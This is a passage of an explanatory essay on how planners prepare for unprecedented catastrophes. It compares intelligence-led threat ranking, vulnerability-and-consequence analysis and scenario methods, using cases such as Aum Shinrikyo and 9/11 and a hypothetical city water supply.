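# Planning for catastrophes without precedent: intelligence-led threat identification, vulnerability and consequence assessment, and structured scenarios

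## What planners do when there is no past event to learn from

Catastrophe planning, a part of emergency management and security work, is how governments, utilities and companies decide which disasters to prepare for and how much to spend on each. For common disasters, they can use records of past events. Insurers have had computer models of hurricanes, earthquakes and floods since the early 1990s, as Coburn, Bowman and colleagues (2013) note in *Cambridge System Shock Risk Framework*, and they rely on these models to sell cover. For an event that has never happened, planners have no such record but must still decide whether to spend money on it.

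Planners approach that decision in four ways, which differ mainly in where they get the list of events worth preparing for. Some start from intelligence about people who mean harm, some from the weak points of the system they are protecting, and some from a procedure that generates possible events. Others try to work with almost no list, and buy equipment and skills that would be useful in many emergencies.

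A hypothetical planner is responsible for a city's water supply. Over the decades, mains have burst, droughts have brought restrictions and power cuts have stopped the pumps, but the supply has never failed for more than a day. The planner can use the repair logs to estimate fairly well how often a district will lose water for six hours, but the logs contain no case of the whole city going without water for three weeks. *Why Horizon Scanning Matters* (2026), published by the BCI, a professional body for business continuity, lists loss of drinking water and a pandemic as the most severe risks in the British government's current assessment.

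### Threat, hazard, vulnerability, consequence

A threat is an actor or process that could cause harm. A human adversary is a threat only if it has both intent and capability. A group that wants to harm a water company but lacks the means is an adversary but not yet a threat. DHS (2010), the risk lexicon of the US Department of Homeland Security, makes this distinction. A hazard is a source of harm that nobody directs at a target, such as a flood or a badly maintained storage tank. The lexicon is slightly inconsistent here, since one entry reserves "threat" for directed harm and another also includes natural occurrences. Separating threats from hazards is still useful because adversaries, unlike hazards, react to defences. A saboteur who learns of a new barrier may pick another target.

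A vulnerability is a weakness that allows harm to occur, whatever the cause. If half the city depends on a single trunk main for water, that dependence makes it vulnerable to subsidence, careless digging and sabotage. Consequence is the harm an event causes, in lives, money or lost functions. The lexicon gives, as one example of a lost function, the public having no clean drinking water after an earthquake.

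DHS splits the likelihood of a deliberate attack into the chance that someone attempts it (the threat) and the chance that the attempt succeeds (the vulnerability). In the lexicon's worked example, staff fail to stop an attempt one time in ten and security equipment fails three times in ten. If the two fail independently, 3% of attempts succeed (0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03). A utility can check both failure rates with drills and inspections, but drills can't measure how likely an attempt is. For an attack without precedent, much of the uncertainty is about that likelihood.

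### Three questions about risk

A good deal of modern risk analysis goes back to two American consultants, many of whose examples came from nuclear power. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, proposed that anyone analysing a risk is answering three questions. What can happen? How likely is it? If it does happen, what are the consequences? Each possible event becomes a row in a table, with a scenario *s*, a probability *p* and a measure of damage *x*. The risk is the whole table, a set of triplets:

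$$R = \{(s_i, p_i, x_i)\}, \quad i = 1, 2, \ldots, N$$

Engineers often shorten this to probability multiplied by consequence, which gives an answer in, say, euros per year (TU Delft, *Definition of Risk*). Kaplan and Garrick thought it misleading. Suppose the water planner compares a one-in-ten annual chance of an outage costing £1 million with a one-in-ten-thousand chance of an outage costing £1 billion. Both come to £100,000 a year, yet the city could pay for the small outage out of its repairs budget and might never fully recover from the large one. Kaplan and Garrick therefore keep the rows separate, sort them by damage and add up the probabilities from the worst row, so that each row shows the chance of damage at least that bad. Plotting these totals against damage gives a risk curve, with catastrophes at its far end.

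They also define a hazard, in this notation, as the same table without the probability column: a set of pairs, $(s_i, x_i)$. This is roughly the planner's position with the three-week outage. The planner can describe the event and make a fair attempt at costing it, but has no probability to put in the middle column.

Risk, as Kaplan and Garrick define it, depends on what the observer knows. They recall a case in Los Angeles in which some people put a rattlesnake in a man's mailbox. The man would have said that reaching in was not risky, but anyone who knew about the snake would have said it was. Kaplan and Garrick therefore count awareness of a danger as a safeguard, along with physical safeguards such as crossing the ocean in a liner instead of a rowboat.

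Critics of the Reactor Safety Study, a 1975 American assessment of accidents at nuclear power plants, argued that a finite list of scenarios cannot cover infinite possibilities, and that the danger lies in whatever the analysts failed to think of. Kaplan and Garrick agreed, but replied that this counts equally against every alternative to building reactors, since the risk analysis each one needs would have the same gap. They then added a row to their table of scenarios, $s_{N+1}$, called "other", to hold every scenario not listed elsewhere. They argued that analysts can estimate its probability because they always have one piece of evidence, the fact that none of these scenarios has happened yet.

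A separate statistical literature addresses how much that evidence is worth. Even if the statistics work, they do more to complete the table than to help the planner. Each row needs a damage figure as well as a probability, and planners cannot estimate the damage from an event or rehearse for it until someone has described it. They therefore first have to ask what can happen.

### Four things people mean by "unprecedented"

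"Unprecedented" and "unforeseeable" together cover at least four different situations, though people use the words interchangeably. Planners can do something about most of these situations.

Officials sometimes plan for events that have never been observed. The UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026), for example, lists a future pandemic caused by an as-yet unknown pathogen. How unprecedented such an event is depends on how narrowly we define it, since pandemics have occurred since ancient times.

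Planners can also fail to imagine an event that has happened before. Coburn, Bowman and colleagues (2014), in *A Taxonomy of Threats for Complex Risk Management*, mention volcanic ash clouds like those from Laki, in Iceland, in 1783. Insurers could foresee and analyse another such eruption, but many of them may never have considered it.

Sometimes people foresee an unprecedented disaster, but decision-makers dismiss the possibility. In 2008, engineers working for the Tokyo Electric Power Company calculated that a tsunami of more than 15 metres could reach the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant. Managers doubted the assumptions and ordered further study instead of building new defences. In March 2011, a tsunami of about that height flooded the plant, and three reactors melted down.

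That leaves events that nobody could have foreseen with the knowledge of the time. Coburn and colleagues use the collapse of the Soviet Union as their example of a "black swan", the term Nassim Taleb popularised for extreme events that make sense only in retrospect. Even this example is doubtful, because the Soviet dissident Andrei Amalrik published an essay in 1970 titled *Will the Soviet Union Survive Until 1984?* Such events must exist, since no method can list a harm whose mechanism nobody yet understands, but it is hard to name one for which the archives contain no earlier warning.

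Coburn and colleagues think that talk of black swans has made planners fatalistic. Nearly all large catastrophes, they argue, come from a process that has occurred before in some other place or form. The attacks of September 2001 surprised almost everyone by their scale, but people have recorded acts of terrorism for centuries. This is a fair answer to the fatalist. It is less help to someone with a budget to allocate, as they partly concede, because a heading such as "terrorism" does not settle what form the next attack will take or how bad it will be. Their 2014 taxonomy, which they compiled from a thousand years of history, disaster catalogues, studies of counterfactuals and peer review, has 55 types of threat. "Water supply failure" is one of them. The water planner can therefore find the event on a respectable list and still not know which cause to guard against, or whether to stock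 up for a week or a season. (The taxonomy also keeps a heading called "Other".)

### The likelihood-impact grid

Planners commonly turn their list into a risk register, an official ranking of risks by likelihood and impact, and display it on a grid. Staffordshire Prepared's *SRF Community Risk Matrix* (2026), which covers an English county, shows the usual layout. Its five rows run from very low to very high impact, and its five columns give likelihoods of below 0.2%, 0.2 to 1%, 1 to 5%, 5 to 25%, and above 25%. Each risk has a number, placed in a cell whose colour means low, moderate, severe or critical.

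A risk's position on such a grid gives only limited information. The Cabinet Office's *Risk assessments* page defines likelihood on the national grid as the chance that the "reasonable worst-case scenario", the worst plausible form of the risk, occurs at least once in the assessment period. Officials judge the impact of that scenario across seven categories. The grid therefore shows a single point in place of Kaplan and Garrick's whole curve. The scores are also labels for bands, not quantities. On the Staffordshire scale, an event scored 4 for likelihood can be anywhere from 5 to 125 times as likely as one scored 2. The bottom band is the crudest, since it includes both an event with a chance of one in six hundred and one with a chance of one in a million, and a planner with no record to go on may well put an unprecedented event there. Impact scores also depend on whose grid it is. Staffordshire's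 planners rate an international terrorist attack with strategic implications as very likely and very low in impact, presumably because they are scoring the impact on Staffordshire.

Planners can and do argue about all of this, but only for risks that somebody has already identified. Under the international standard for risk management, as James Cook University's *Module 3. Risk management process by life cycle phase* sets out, planners identify a risk, then analyse it, then evaluate it. A risk that nobody has identified gets no score, and probably no budget and no official responsible for it.

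This is why people lobby over what goes on the list. In April 2026 four British MPs wrote to a minister and two committee chairs asking for risks from the country's lack of "digital sovereignty" to be added to the national register, according to *Calling for changes to the national risk register* by Berry (2026), one of the four. In July the government added seven risks, including a cyber attack on water infrastructure, and removed one, according to the Cabinet Office's *Risk of democratic interference added to National Risk Register* (2026). A risk can easily get onto a list after it has happened, as with another of the seven, "digital resilience failure", which draws on lessons from the CrowdStrike computer outage of July 2024.

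### Where the list comes from

For an event that has not happened, the entry has to come from somewhere else.

When there is no past event to learn from, planners can use evidence about the people who might cause a catastrophe. Intelligence-led prioritisation ranks threats by what analysts have collected on actors' intent and capability. A water planner, for example, would ask the police and the security services who has shown an interest in utilities and what those people are able to do, then spend money on the threats with the most evidence behind them. This method is powerful when such intelligence exists, but it doesn't help with drought or subsidence, which involve no intent.

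A planner can also examine a city's water system for what could break and what would happen if it did, without asking who might attack it. The list would include a trunk main that serves half the city and a treatment chemical that comes from a single supplier. For each item, the planner works out how its loss would affect hospitals, homes and firefighting after a day, three days and three weeks. If the city could not cope with the loss, the item stays on the list even when nobody can name a likely cause.

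Structured scenario methods use a set procedure to produce the list. The planner chooses some dimensions in advance, say six kinds of cause, five parts of the supply system and four durations, and works through the 120 combinations. Or the planner builds a model of the system and considers how each part might go wrong. Many of the results will be uninteresting and some will be impossible. But a colleague can check which combinations the planner considered, which is hard to do with a list drawn up in a meeting.

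Capability-based planning mostly avoids choosing a particular event to plan for. It best suits deep uncertainty, in which experts cannot agree on the model, the probabilities or the value of the outcomes. Planners ask what responders would have to be able to do across many scenarios and fund those capabilities, such as delivering drinking water by tanker, keeping hospitals supplied and telling residents whether the tap water is safe. A tanker is as useful after a flood as after a pump failure. This is probably as near as anyone comes to preparing for Kaplan and Garrick's "other" row, although planners still need a few scenarios to decide how many tankers to buy.

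## The case for starting from intelligence about threats

Planners have no past cases to study for an attack that has never happened, but the people who might carry it out have often made threats, bought equipment, attacked other targets or fallen out with former members of their group. Planners who start from intelligence think this history is the best evidence they can get. CNA (2025), an American research organisation, recommends the approach particularly for "unprecedented missions". It advises officials who manage the aftermath of disasters to establish first who has the intent and ability to harm the United States, then which targets those people would probably choose and how they might attack.

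### From a question to a budget

Intelligence agencies describe their work as a cycle. A decision-maker sets requirements, which are the questions that need answers. Collectors gather information, analysts assess it, and their report goes back to the decision-maker, who acts on it and asks new questions. Planners who start from intelligence rank the threats that the analysts describe and divide the budget according to that ranking.

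Suppose the water planner asks who could stop the city's supply for more than a week, and whether any of them wants to. (Asking only what threatens the supply would produce answers ranging from vandalism to war.) The planner might then collect police reports of trespass at reservoirs, alerts from the national cyber security agency, other utilities' accounts of attempted break-ins and the company's list of former staff whose passes still work.

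Analysts then assess intent and capability. The IAEA's *National Nuclear Security Threat Assessment, Design Basis Threats and Representative Threat Statements* (2021), a guide for governments from the International Atomic Energy Agency, lists twenty attributes to look for, including funding, planning skills, willingness to die and local sympathisers. It also asks analysts to consider a source's technical expertise as well as its trustworthiness, since an honest informant can misunderstand what he saw. The water planner might end up with something like this invented table:

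| Possible adversary | Intent | Capability | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ransomware gang | Extorted two other utilities this year | Can reach office computers, perhaps pump controls | Separate the networks; practise running pumps by hand |
| Dismissed contractor | Has threatened a manager | Knows the site and still has a pass | Cancel the pass; change the codes |
| Protest group | Wants publicity; has never damaged anything | Bolt cutters | Keep the present fence and patrols |
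| Foreign military | No known interest in this city | Could probably disable the whole system | Unclear |

The planner can cancel the pass that afternoon, and would probably spend most of the money on the gang. The foreign military is harder to rank, because it comes first by capability and last by evidence of intent. The IAEA guide advises caution about dropping a highly capable adversary only because it seems to lack a motive, and says analysts should consider how much they trust their information about that motive.

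### Indications and warning

Cynthia Grabo worked on warning for American intelligence for about three decades and wrote a classified handbook on the subject in the early 1970s. A shorter public version, *Anticipating Surprise*, came out in 2002. Her method relies on the fact that an army can hardly attack without preparing. It has to call up reservists, move fuel and ammunition forward, cancel leave and clear hospital beds. Analysts list these steps in advance as indicators and watch for them. Evidence that a step is under way is called an indication.

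A single indicator proves little, because armies make many of the same preparations for exercises as for war. Suppose the chance of war in a given month is 1 in 1,000, and that an army cancels leave before nine in ten attacks but also in one in ten quiet months. News of cancelled leave then multiplies the odds of war by nine, raising the chance to just under 1%. A second indicator of the same strength raises it to about 7.5%, and a third to about 42%. These figures assume that the indicators are independent, but often they aren't, because a large exercise can produce all three at once. Egypt and Syria massed troops before attacking Israel in the autumn of 1973, but American analysts had seen earlier Egyptian exercises and thought war unlikely. The official post-mortem, quoted in Batchelder's *Combating Surprise*, called their analysis "quite simply, obviously, and starkly—wrong".

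Grabo also held that a warning does not exist until it reaches someone who can act on it. Proctor (2024) builds a theory of warning on a similar idea, treating warning as a process in which intelligence services communicate threats to prompt a response. Since Grabo's work, analysts have drawn up indicator lists for famines, coups and, more recently, AI systems.

### The design basis threat

Those who protect nuclear sites need to know in advance how strong an attack to prepare for, because walls and guard forces take years to put in place. A design basis threat describes the attackers that a site must be able to defeat: how many there are, what weapons, tools and skills they have, and whether anyone inside is helping them. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has two design basis threats, one for sabotage and one for the theft of certain nuclear material, according to its *Threat Assessment*.

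The IAEA guide divides the work into five tasks. Officials first screen the national threat assessment for adversaries who could cause an unacceptable release of radiation and might want to. They should keep an adversary on the list even if the existing guards would stop it, because the operator might later remove those guards if the design basis threat did not require them. Second, they group similar adversaries into types. Each type has to be credible as a whole, so officials should not simply combine the most extreme features of every real adversary. Third, they adjust the types for policy, usually raising the assumed capabilities out of caution or lowering them to limit cost. Fourth, they fit the description to the particular site. Finally, they consult other agencies and adopt it.

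Dealing with stronger attackers is mainly the state's job, though the operator may still have to help. How officials divide the responsibility depends partly on cost and on who has the means to respond. When the American regulator revised its requirements in 2007, it left attacks by large aircraft out of the design basis threat and relied on the military and airport security to prevent them, but it required plants to prepare for large fires and explosions, whatever their cause.

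### Intelligence-led policing

Police forces apply the same cycle to crimes that happen every week. In the 1990s Kent Constabulary, in south-east England, passed less serious calls to other agencies and moved officers into intelligence units, which concentrated at first on property crime. A fairly small number of people commit a large share of burglaries and car thefts, so the units tried to identify them and directed patrols and investigations at them. American justice officials later credited the change with a 24% fall in crime over three years, though crime was also falling across England and Wales for much of the decade.

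Burglars tend to reoffend, so last month's burglaries are evidence about next month's, and a police commander who picks the wrong suspects finds out quickly. A planner preparing for an unprecedented attack has no past attacks of that kind to learn from and gets no quick feedback on mistakes.

### The argument for the method

Planners can think of many more ways to cut off a city's water than they have the budget to guard against, so they have to leave nearly all of them out. Defenders of intelligence-led prioritisation say that evidence about real adversaries is a better reason for leaving a threat out than a feeling that it is far-fetched. The IAEA's *Design Basis Threat helps strengthen physical protection systems* makes a similar claim for the design basis threat, which it says helps to make protection effective "without being overdesigned".

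Real adversaries also leave traces. *Adapting to the New Terrorism Landscape 25 Years After 9/11* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, points out that most attackers have to obtain a weapon, and that families and authorities can often see the pattern beforehand. A larger plot should leave more traces, because it generally needs more people, money, materials and rehearsal. So starting from intelligence should work better for catastrophes than for lone gunmen, although a hacker can do a great deal of damage from home.

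Some evidence also suggests that analysts are good at forecasting. *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014) examined reports from March 2005 to December 2011 by fifteen analysts who covered the Middle East and Africa in the Canadian government's strategic intelligence unit. The internal versions of these reports gave most forecasts a number from 0 to 10, where 9 meant a 90% chance. The reports contained 3,881 judgments, of which 2,315 were unconditional forecasts, and 1,943 of those had a number. Two experts from outside the analysts' division then worked out what had happened. They could give a clear yes or no about 80% of the time, and after a few more exclusions 1,514 forecasts remained.

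The analysts were on the right side of even odds in 94% of them. Mandel and Barnes also calculated a Brier score, the average squared gap between the probability $f_i$ and the outcome $o_i$, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

$$\bar{B} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(f_i - o_i)^2$$

A perfect forecaster scores 0 and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. The analysts scored 0.074, which rose only to 0.090 when Mandel and Barnes put the ambiguous cases back in with partial marks. The analysts' main fault was underconfidence. Mandel and Barnes cut the typical gap between stated probabilities and actual frequencies from 12.7 to 4.6 percentage points by turning each 75% into 90%, each 90% into 100% and so on. In *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence* (2017), they later studied forecasts expressed in words such as "likely". In the 2,013 forecasts they could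 code, they again found very good accuracy and underconfidence, and no sign that easy topics explained the skill.

These results are impressive, but the 2014 forecasts were about familiar kinds of event. One gave a 10% chance that either of two countries would decide to launch an offensive war within six months. Another concerned whether distrust would keep a country and an armed or political group from forming a closer alliance. All the forecasts had answers within about a year. The average score is also a poor guide to how well analysts forecast rare disasters. If they had given a catastrophe no chance and it had then happened, the miss would have added less than 0.001 to their score.

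In at least one case, long-range forecasts of new things have done much worse. *Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability* (2017) checked forty breakthroughs that the magazine *MIT Technology Review* had predicted. Ten to fifteen years later, only four had passed $10 billion in sales. Magazine writers are not intelligence analysts, and the paper suggests that they did badly because nobody held them to account. The comparison therefore can't show how much of the gap comes from forecasting new things over long periods.

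### What the critics say

Nobody can collect intelligence on a group that doesn't exist yet. A reservoir wall may have to last fifty years, and anyone who attacks it may not have been born yet. The IAEA guide says that a system designed only for currently known threats might not be effective against future ones. It therefore advises officials to consider credible capabilities that no adversary has demonstrated, and allows them to add features of threats about which they have little or no intelligence. This is sensible, but a planner who does it is no longer ranking threats by collected evidence and needs another way to choose what to add.

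Even when an adversary exists, agencies mostly collect on the subjects they already consider important. The Strategist's *Putting global catastrophic risk on the Australian intelligence community's radar* argues that engineered pandemics, nuclear winter and similar dangers were being overlooked in Australia, where the law governing the main assessment agency did not specify whether they were within its scope. The article proposes writing them into the law and producing a regular national assessment. Defenders of intelligence generally reply in the same way, that agencies looking in the wrong place should be given different requirements. That works once somebody has noticed the gap, but no step in the intelligence cycle requires anyone to look for one.

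A related mistake is to assume that no sign of a threat means there is no threat. A RAND commentary of October 2026 argues that before September 2001 the United States "mistook quiet for peace", and is doing so again. The defenders reply that finding no signs is informative when someone has been looking for them. Suppose there is a 1 in 100 chance that a plot exists. If the police would detect four plots in five, finding nothing lowers the chance to about 1 in 500. If they would detect only one in ten, finding nothing lowers it only to about 1 in 111. Analysts should therefore report how hard they looked as well as what they found. But for a new kind of plot, they have no past cases from which to estimate their detection rate.

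Accidents involve no intent for intelligence to detect. Defenders of the intelligence-led approach mostly accept this and say that safety engineers should deal with accidents while security staff deal with adversaries. That division is reasonable until both groups compete for the same money. The water planner then needs a common measure to compare "some evidence of hostile intent" with "this pipe is ninety years old", and the intelligence reports don't provide one.

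The best-known criticism comes from the American historian Roberta Wohlstetter's *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962). American codebreakers were reading Japan's diplomatic messages in 1941, including one that asked the consulate in Honolulu to report where ships lay in the harbour. Officials also saw Japanese requests for information about other ports and evidence that pointed to attacks elsewhere, so the Honolulu message looks like an obvious sign of the attack only in retrospect. The 9/11 Commission's *Foresight—and Hindsight*, a chapter of the official American report on the attacks of September 2001, quotes her remark that a signal is "always crystal clear" after the event.

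Defenders reply that analysts should write down their indicators before the event, when they can't fit them to the outcome, and afterwards record how well the indicators performed. *Beyond the Binary* (Ikani, 2025) also argues that warnings rarely succeed or fail completely, and places their outcomes on a spectrum. A vague warning may still lead commanders to move some ships out of harbour. Wohlstetter, however, concluded that planners should not count on being warned and need defences that work without warning.

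### Aum Shinrikyo before 1995

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious group founded in the 1980s, had thousands of members, plenty of money and several trained chemists. In 1989 its members murdered a lawyer who was working against it, along with his wife and baby son. The group tried and failed to spread botulinum toxin and anthrax in the early 1990s, and nobody outside it recognised these as attacks. In June 1994 members released the nerve agent sarin in Matsumoto, near the homes of judges hearing a case against the group, killing eight people. The police suspected a local man who had reported the poisoning and whose wife was among the victims.

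On 20 March 1995 the group released sarin on the Tokyo subway, killing at least thirteen people and injuring thousands. By then there was a good deal of evidence against it. People living near its compound had complained of fumes in July 1994, soil tests there had found traces of sarin production, and a national newspaper had reported the finding on New Year's Day. The police were preparing a raid, and the group attacked partly to disrupt it.

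Defenders of intelligence can fairly argue that there were traces before the Tokyo sarin attack and the authorities were too slow. The earlier sarin attack, in Matsumoto, is a harder case for them, and it was the one without precedent. The police were wary of investigating a registered religious organisation, and few people were asking whether such a group might make nerve agent. A US Senate subcommittee found later in 1995 that American agencies had not been following the group either. The group had intent and capability, but no agency had made its chemical work an intelligence requirement.

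### 11 September 2001

American intelligence had identified al-Qaeda as a threat before the September 11 attacks. According to the 9/11 Commission, a National Intelligence Estimate of July 1995 predicted terrorist attacks inside the United States and named the White House, the Capitol, Wall Street and civil aviation among the vulnerable points. The Commission also reports that in March 2001 Richard Clarke, the White House's counterterrorism coordinator, told the national security adviser that he thought there were al-Qaeda cells in the country and that terrorists might use a truck bomb, their "weapon of choice", near the White House. Officials therefore knew roughly who might attack and where, but were thinking about the wrong weapon.

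The 9/11 Commission found failures of imagination, policy, capabilities and management. It also found that the idea of using an aircraft as a weapon was not new. In 1995 a captured plotter had told the Philippine police about a plan to fly a plane into the CIA's headquarters. American aviation security officials had considered suicide hijackings too, but thought them unlikely, partly because hijackers who died could not bargain for the release of prisoners. The CIA's Counterterrorist Center never analysed how a group might use a hijacked aircraft as a weapon. The Commission argued that such an analysis would soon have shown that the plotters needed someone willing to die and able to fly a large jet. The Center could then have made flight training an indicator. In the summer of 2001 an FBI agent in Phoenix reported suspicious interest in flight training, and agents in Minnesota arrested a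 flight student, Zacarias Moussaoui, but no warning system was set up to detect either.

The 9/11 Commission concluded that the warning methods developed after Pearl Harbor had not failed, because nobody had really tried them on al-Qaeda. This is probably the best defence of intelligence-led planning. It is uncertain whether treating flight training as a warning sign would have stopped the attack, since thousands of harmless people learn to fly every year. The methods also depend on somebody first working out how an attack might happen, so that analysts know which signs to watch for. More reports about al-Qaeda's intentions would not have been a substitute for that work. The Commission recommended making the exercise of imagination a routine, even bureaucratic, part of government.

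### What the water planner would get

A city's water company would see little secret intelligence. Under the prescriptive approach in the IAEA guide, the regulator turns the threat assessment into rules and gives operators only the rules. A water company regulated this way might have to install a particular lock without knowing whom it was meant to keep out. The company could still learn a lot about threats from the police, other utilities and its own staff.

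With that information the planner could prepare reasonably well for the ransomware gang, which has attacked similar companies and will probably do so again, and for the contractor with the grudge, provided that someone reports the threat. A contractor who keeps his grudge to himself would not appear in the table. The table would also omit the trunk main that half the city depends on. The planner would have to find the same replacement pipe whatever broke the main, but under this method the main gets money only if someone appears to be planning to attack it.

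## The case for starting from vulnerability and consequence

Planners who start from vulnerability and consequence first identify the losses that a city could not accept, such as three weeks without water. They then work backwards to the failures that would produce those losses, and only afterwards ask who or what might cause those failures.

Starting from vulnerability and consequence suits unprecedented events because planners can study a system before any threat to it has appeared. A water planner can inspect the trunk main, read the drawings and shut a valve to see which districts lose supply. There may be hundreds of ways to cut off a city's water, including some that nobody has thought of, but most would work by disabling the source, the treatment works, the pumps, the power or the pipes. Protecting the pumps against a known danger will therefore often protect them against a few unknown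 ones too.

### Five phases for protecting a site

McGill, Ayyub and Kaminskiy (2007), in *Risk Analysis for Critical Asset Protection*, turned this idea into a calculation for a single site, such as a factory or a communications tower, which they call asset-driven analysis. A threat-driven analysis starts instead from attacks for which there is supporting intelligence. They think the threat-driven approach works for dangers with a long record but can miss new attacks an inventive adversary devises.

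In the first phase, planners list the parts the site needs to function and pair each with every kind of attack. The sample grid has eleven kinds of attack and six kinds of target, and marks 27 of the 66 pairs as plausible, including a cyber attack on a computer network but not a biological attack on one. Planners don't need evidence that anyone intends to carry out these attacks.

The second phase estimates the loss if an attack succeeds. Planners start from the worst possible loss, $L_{max}$, multiply it by the fraction that an attack of a given strength would cause, $V_P$, and subtract what the emergency response would save, $E_R$:

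$$L = L_{max} \times V_P \times (1 - E_R)$$

In an invented example, an explosion at a chemical tank could kill at most 50 people. A medium-sized bomb would do 60% of that harm, or 30 deaths, and the response would prevent a fifth of those, leaving 24.

The third phase estimates the chance that an attack would succeed. Guards have to detect, reach and overpower the attacker, and the attack succeeds if they fail at any of these. At the invented site, someone carrying a bomb through the main gate succeeds 16% of the time, but a truck bomb at the same gate practically always succeeds. Multiplying the chance of success by the loss from a successful attack gives the conditional risk, the expected loss if someone attempts that attack. For the truck bomb, it is 31 deaths and about $13.6 million of damage.

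McGill and colleagues consider the threat only in the fourth phase. They take experts' estimate of the yearly rate of attacks and divide it among targets and attack methods according to how attractive each would look to the attacker. Planners who know little about the attacker can assume he wants to do as much damage as possible and knows the site as well as its owner does. This gives an upper limit on the risk, but only if the experts' yearly rate is right.

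In the last phase, planners compare the costs and benefits of possible defences. In the example, which uses invented numbers, two of the three defences increase the expected annual loss. Tighter access control costs $1,000 a year and raises the loss from $18,899 to $19,003, while better detection at the perimeter costs $2,500 and raises it to $19,248. Both increases occur because attackers switch to methods that the new defence does not stop, though they are much smaller than the uncertainty in the estimates. Vehicle barriers cost $5,000 and cut the loss to $2,935. A planner who looked only at the weakness each defence fixed would have bought all three.

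### Threat times vulnerability times consequence

Many American assessments of terrorism have squeezed this kind of analysis into one line:

$$\text{Risk} = \text{Threat} \times \text{Vulnerability} \times \text{Consequence}$$

McGill and colleagues interpret the formula "Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence" as combining every threat with every vulnerability and every consequence (a Cartesian product). Planners more often multiply three numbers, one for each term. Cox (2008), in *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”*, objected that this ignores correlation between the terms.

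Suppose that sites A and B each have a mean threat of 0.5 and a mean vulnerability of 0.5, and that a successful attack would cause a loss of 100 at A and 150 at B. The formula gives a risk of 25 for A (0.5 × 0.5 × 100) and 37.5 for B, so the planner protects B first. But suppose that threat and vulnerability are each either 0 or 1 on any given night. At A they are always 1 on the same nights, perhaps because a bribed guard tells the attackers when the alarm is off. The attackers come on half of all nights and succeed every time, so the true risk is 50. At B they are never both 1 on the same night, perhaps because the police warn the site before each attempt and it calls in more guards. Every attack on B fails, so the true risk there is 0 and the planner has spent money on the site that didn't need it.

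The error is the covariance, which measures how far threat and vulnerability rise and fall together:

$$E[TV] = E[T]\,E[V] + \mathrm{Cov}(T,V)$$

The covariance is +0.25 at A and −0.25 at B. Multiplied by the consequences, it adds 25 to the formula's figure for A and subtracts 37.5 from the figure for B.

Defenders of the formula correctly point out that multiplying gives the right answers under DHS's definition of vulnerability, which counts only the nights when somebody attacks. Vulnerability is then 1 at A and 0 at B. But a utility that tests its guards on ordinary nights will measure 0.5 at both sites. To measure vulnerability as DHS defines it, the utility would have to test them on the nights an attacker would choose.

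Cox also objected that the formula's risks cannot be added across sites and that its three inputs are subjective. He preferred a two-level calculation, in which the defender works out the attacker's best response to each possible defence and then uses those responses to choose a defence.

### Can planners put probabilities on people who adapt?

In 2006 the US Department of Homeland Security completed an assessment of bioterrorism that treated an attack as a chain of events, from the choice of a pathogen to its release, with probabilities estimated by experts. The National Research Council reviewed the assessment in 2008 and told the department not to rely on it in its existing form. One of the Council's main complaints was that the model treated terrorists' decisions as chance events.

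In 2010, Barry Ezell and four colleagues defended probabilistic methods as one set of tools among several. They argued that every probability depends on what the analyst knows at the time, and that terrorism does not differ fundamentally from floods or machinery in this respect. Brown and Cox (2011) challenged that claim with a series of small examples in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*.

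In one example, experts rank five attacks by likelihood and the attacker learns the ranking. He avoids the top two because he expects defences against them, and the bottom two because they would probably fail, so he carries out the third. The ranking has prevented the attacks the experts thought most likely, whereas ranking earthquakes by likelihood cannot change which one occurs.

Keeping the ranking secret would not solve the problem. In another example, an attack has a 60% chance of success at one port and a 30% chance at a second. The defender has enough money to cut the deaths from a successful attack from a million to 100,000 at one port, or to 200,000 at each. If the attackers choose the port with the better odds, defending only the first port saves 540,000 lives on average, against 480,000 for splitting the money. But the attackers may be able to find out beforehand whether an attack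 on the first port would work. Four times in ten they would learn that it wouldn't, and try the second port instead. Splitting the money would then save 576,000 lives on average, while spending it all on the first port would still save 540,000. The best defence therefore depends on what the attackers can find out, which the defender may not know.

Past attacks can mislead as well. Brown and Cox imagine a defender with good records of two types of attack:

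| | Type A attacks that succeeded | Type B attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Elite attackers | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Ordinary attackers | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| All attackers | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

Both groups of attackers succeed more often with type B. Type A looks more dangerous in the bottom row only because the elite attackers have mostly used it. A defender who sees only that row will strengthen defences against type A, and if this pushes everyone towards type B, the success rate within each group roughly doubles.

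Ezell and his colleague Andrew Collins responded in a letter that intelligence analysts do consider what terrorists know, and that toy examples could not show that other methods would work at full scale. Brown and Cox (2011), in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful*, answered that analysts cannot consider facts that only the terrorists know, and that a single counterexample disproves a general claim.

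Brown and Cox's argument is logically stronger, but their examples show only that multiplying the three numbers can send money to the wrong place, not how often it does. Their alternative also needs information, because the defender must list the probabilities an attacker might plausibly hold before choosing the defence whose worst result across that list is least bad.

Brown and Cox also overstate the case against experts. Citing the psychologist Philip Tetlock, they write that expert forecasts of political and military events tend to be slightly less useful than random guesses. Mandel and Barnes later studied Canadian intelligence analysts who did far better than that, though on familiar kinds of event. Brown and Cox are more convincing about a forecasting system that the Pentagon's research agency had commissioned, for which Ezell had cited a target of 80% accuracy. An evaluation found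 that crude models could come close to the target largely by predicting that existing conflicts would continue, a method that misses every new war.

The National Research Council published a broader review of DHS's methods in 2010. It accepted that risk depends on threat, vulnerability and consequence, but warned against simply multiplying the three for terrorism, where each affects the others. Apart from the work on natural disasters, it found that no DHS methods were yet good enough to support decisions, because their validity and reliability were untested.

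Brown and Cox recommend spending less effort guessing where terrorists will strike and more working out which investments would keep services running. They point out that an attack on an electricity substation matters mainly if it could cause a blackout like the one across the north-eastern United States in 2003. An engineer can investigate that possibility without knowing anything about terrorists.

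### Assuming that the attacker is already inside

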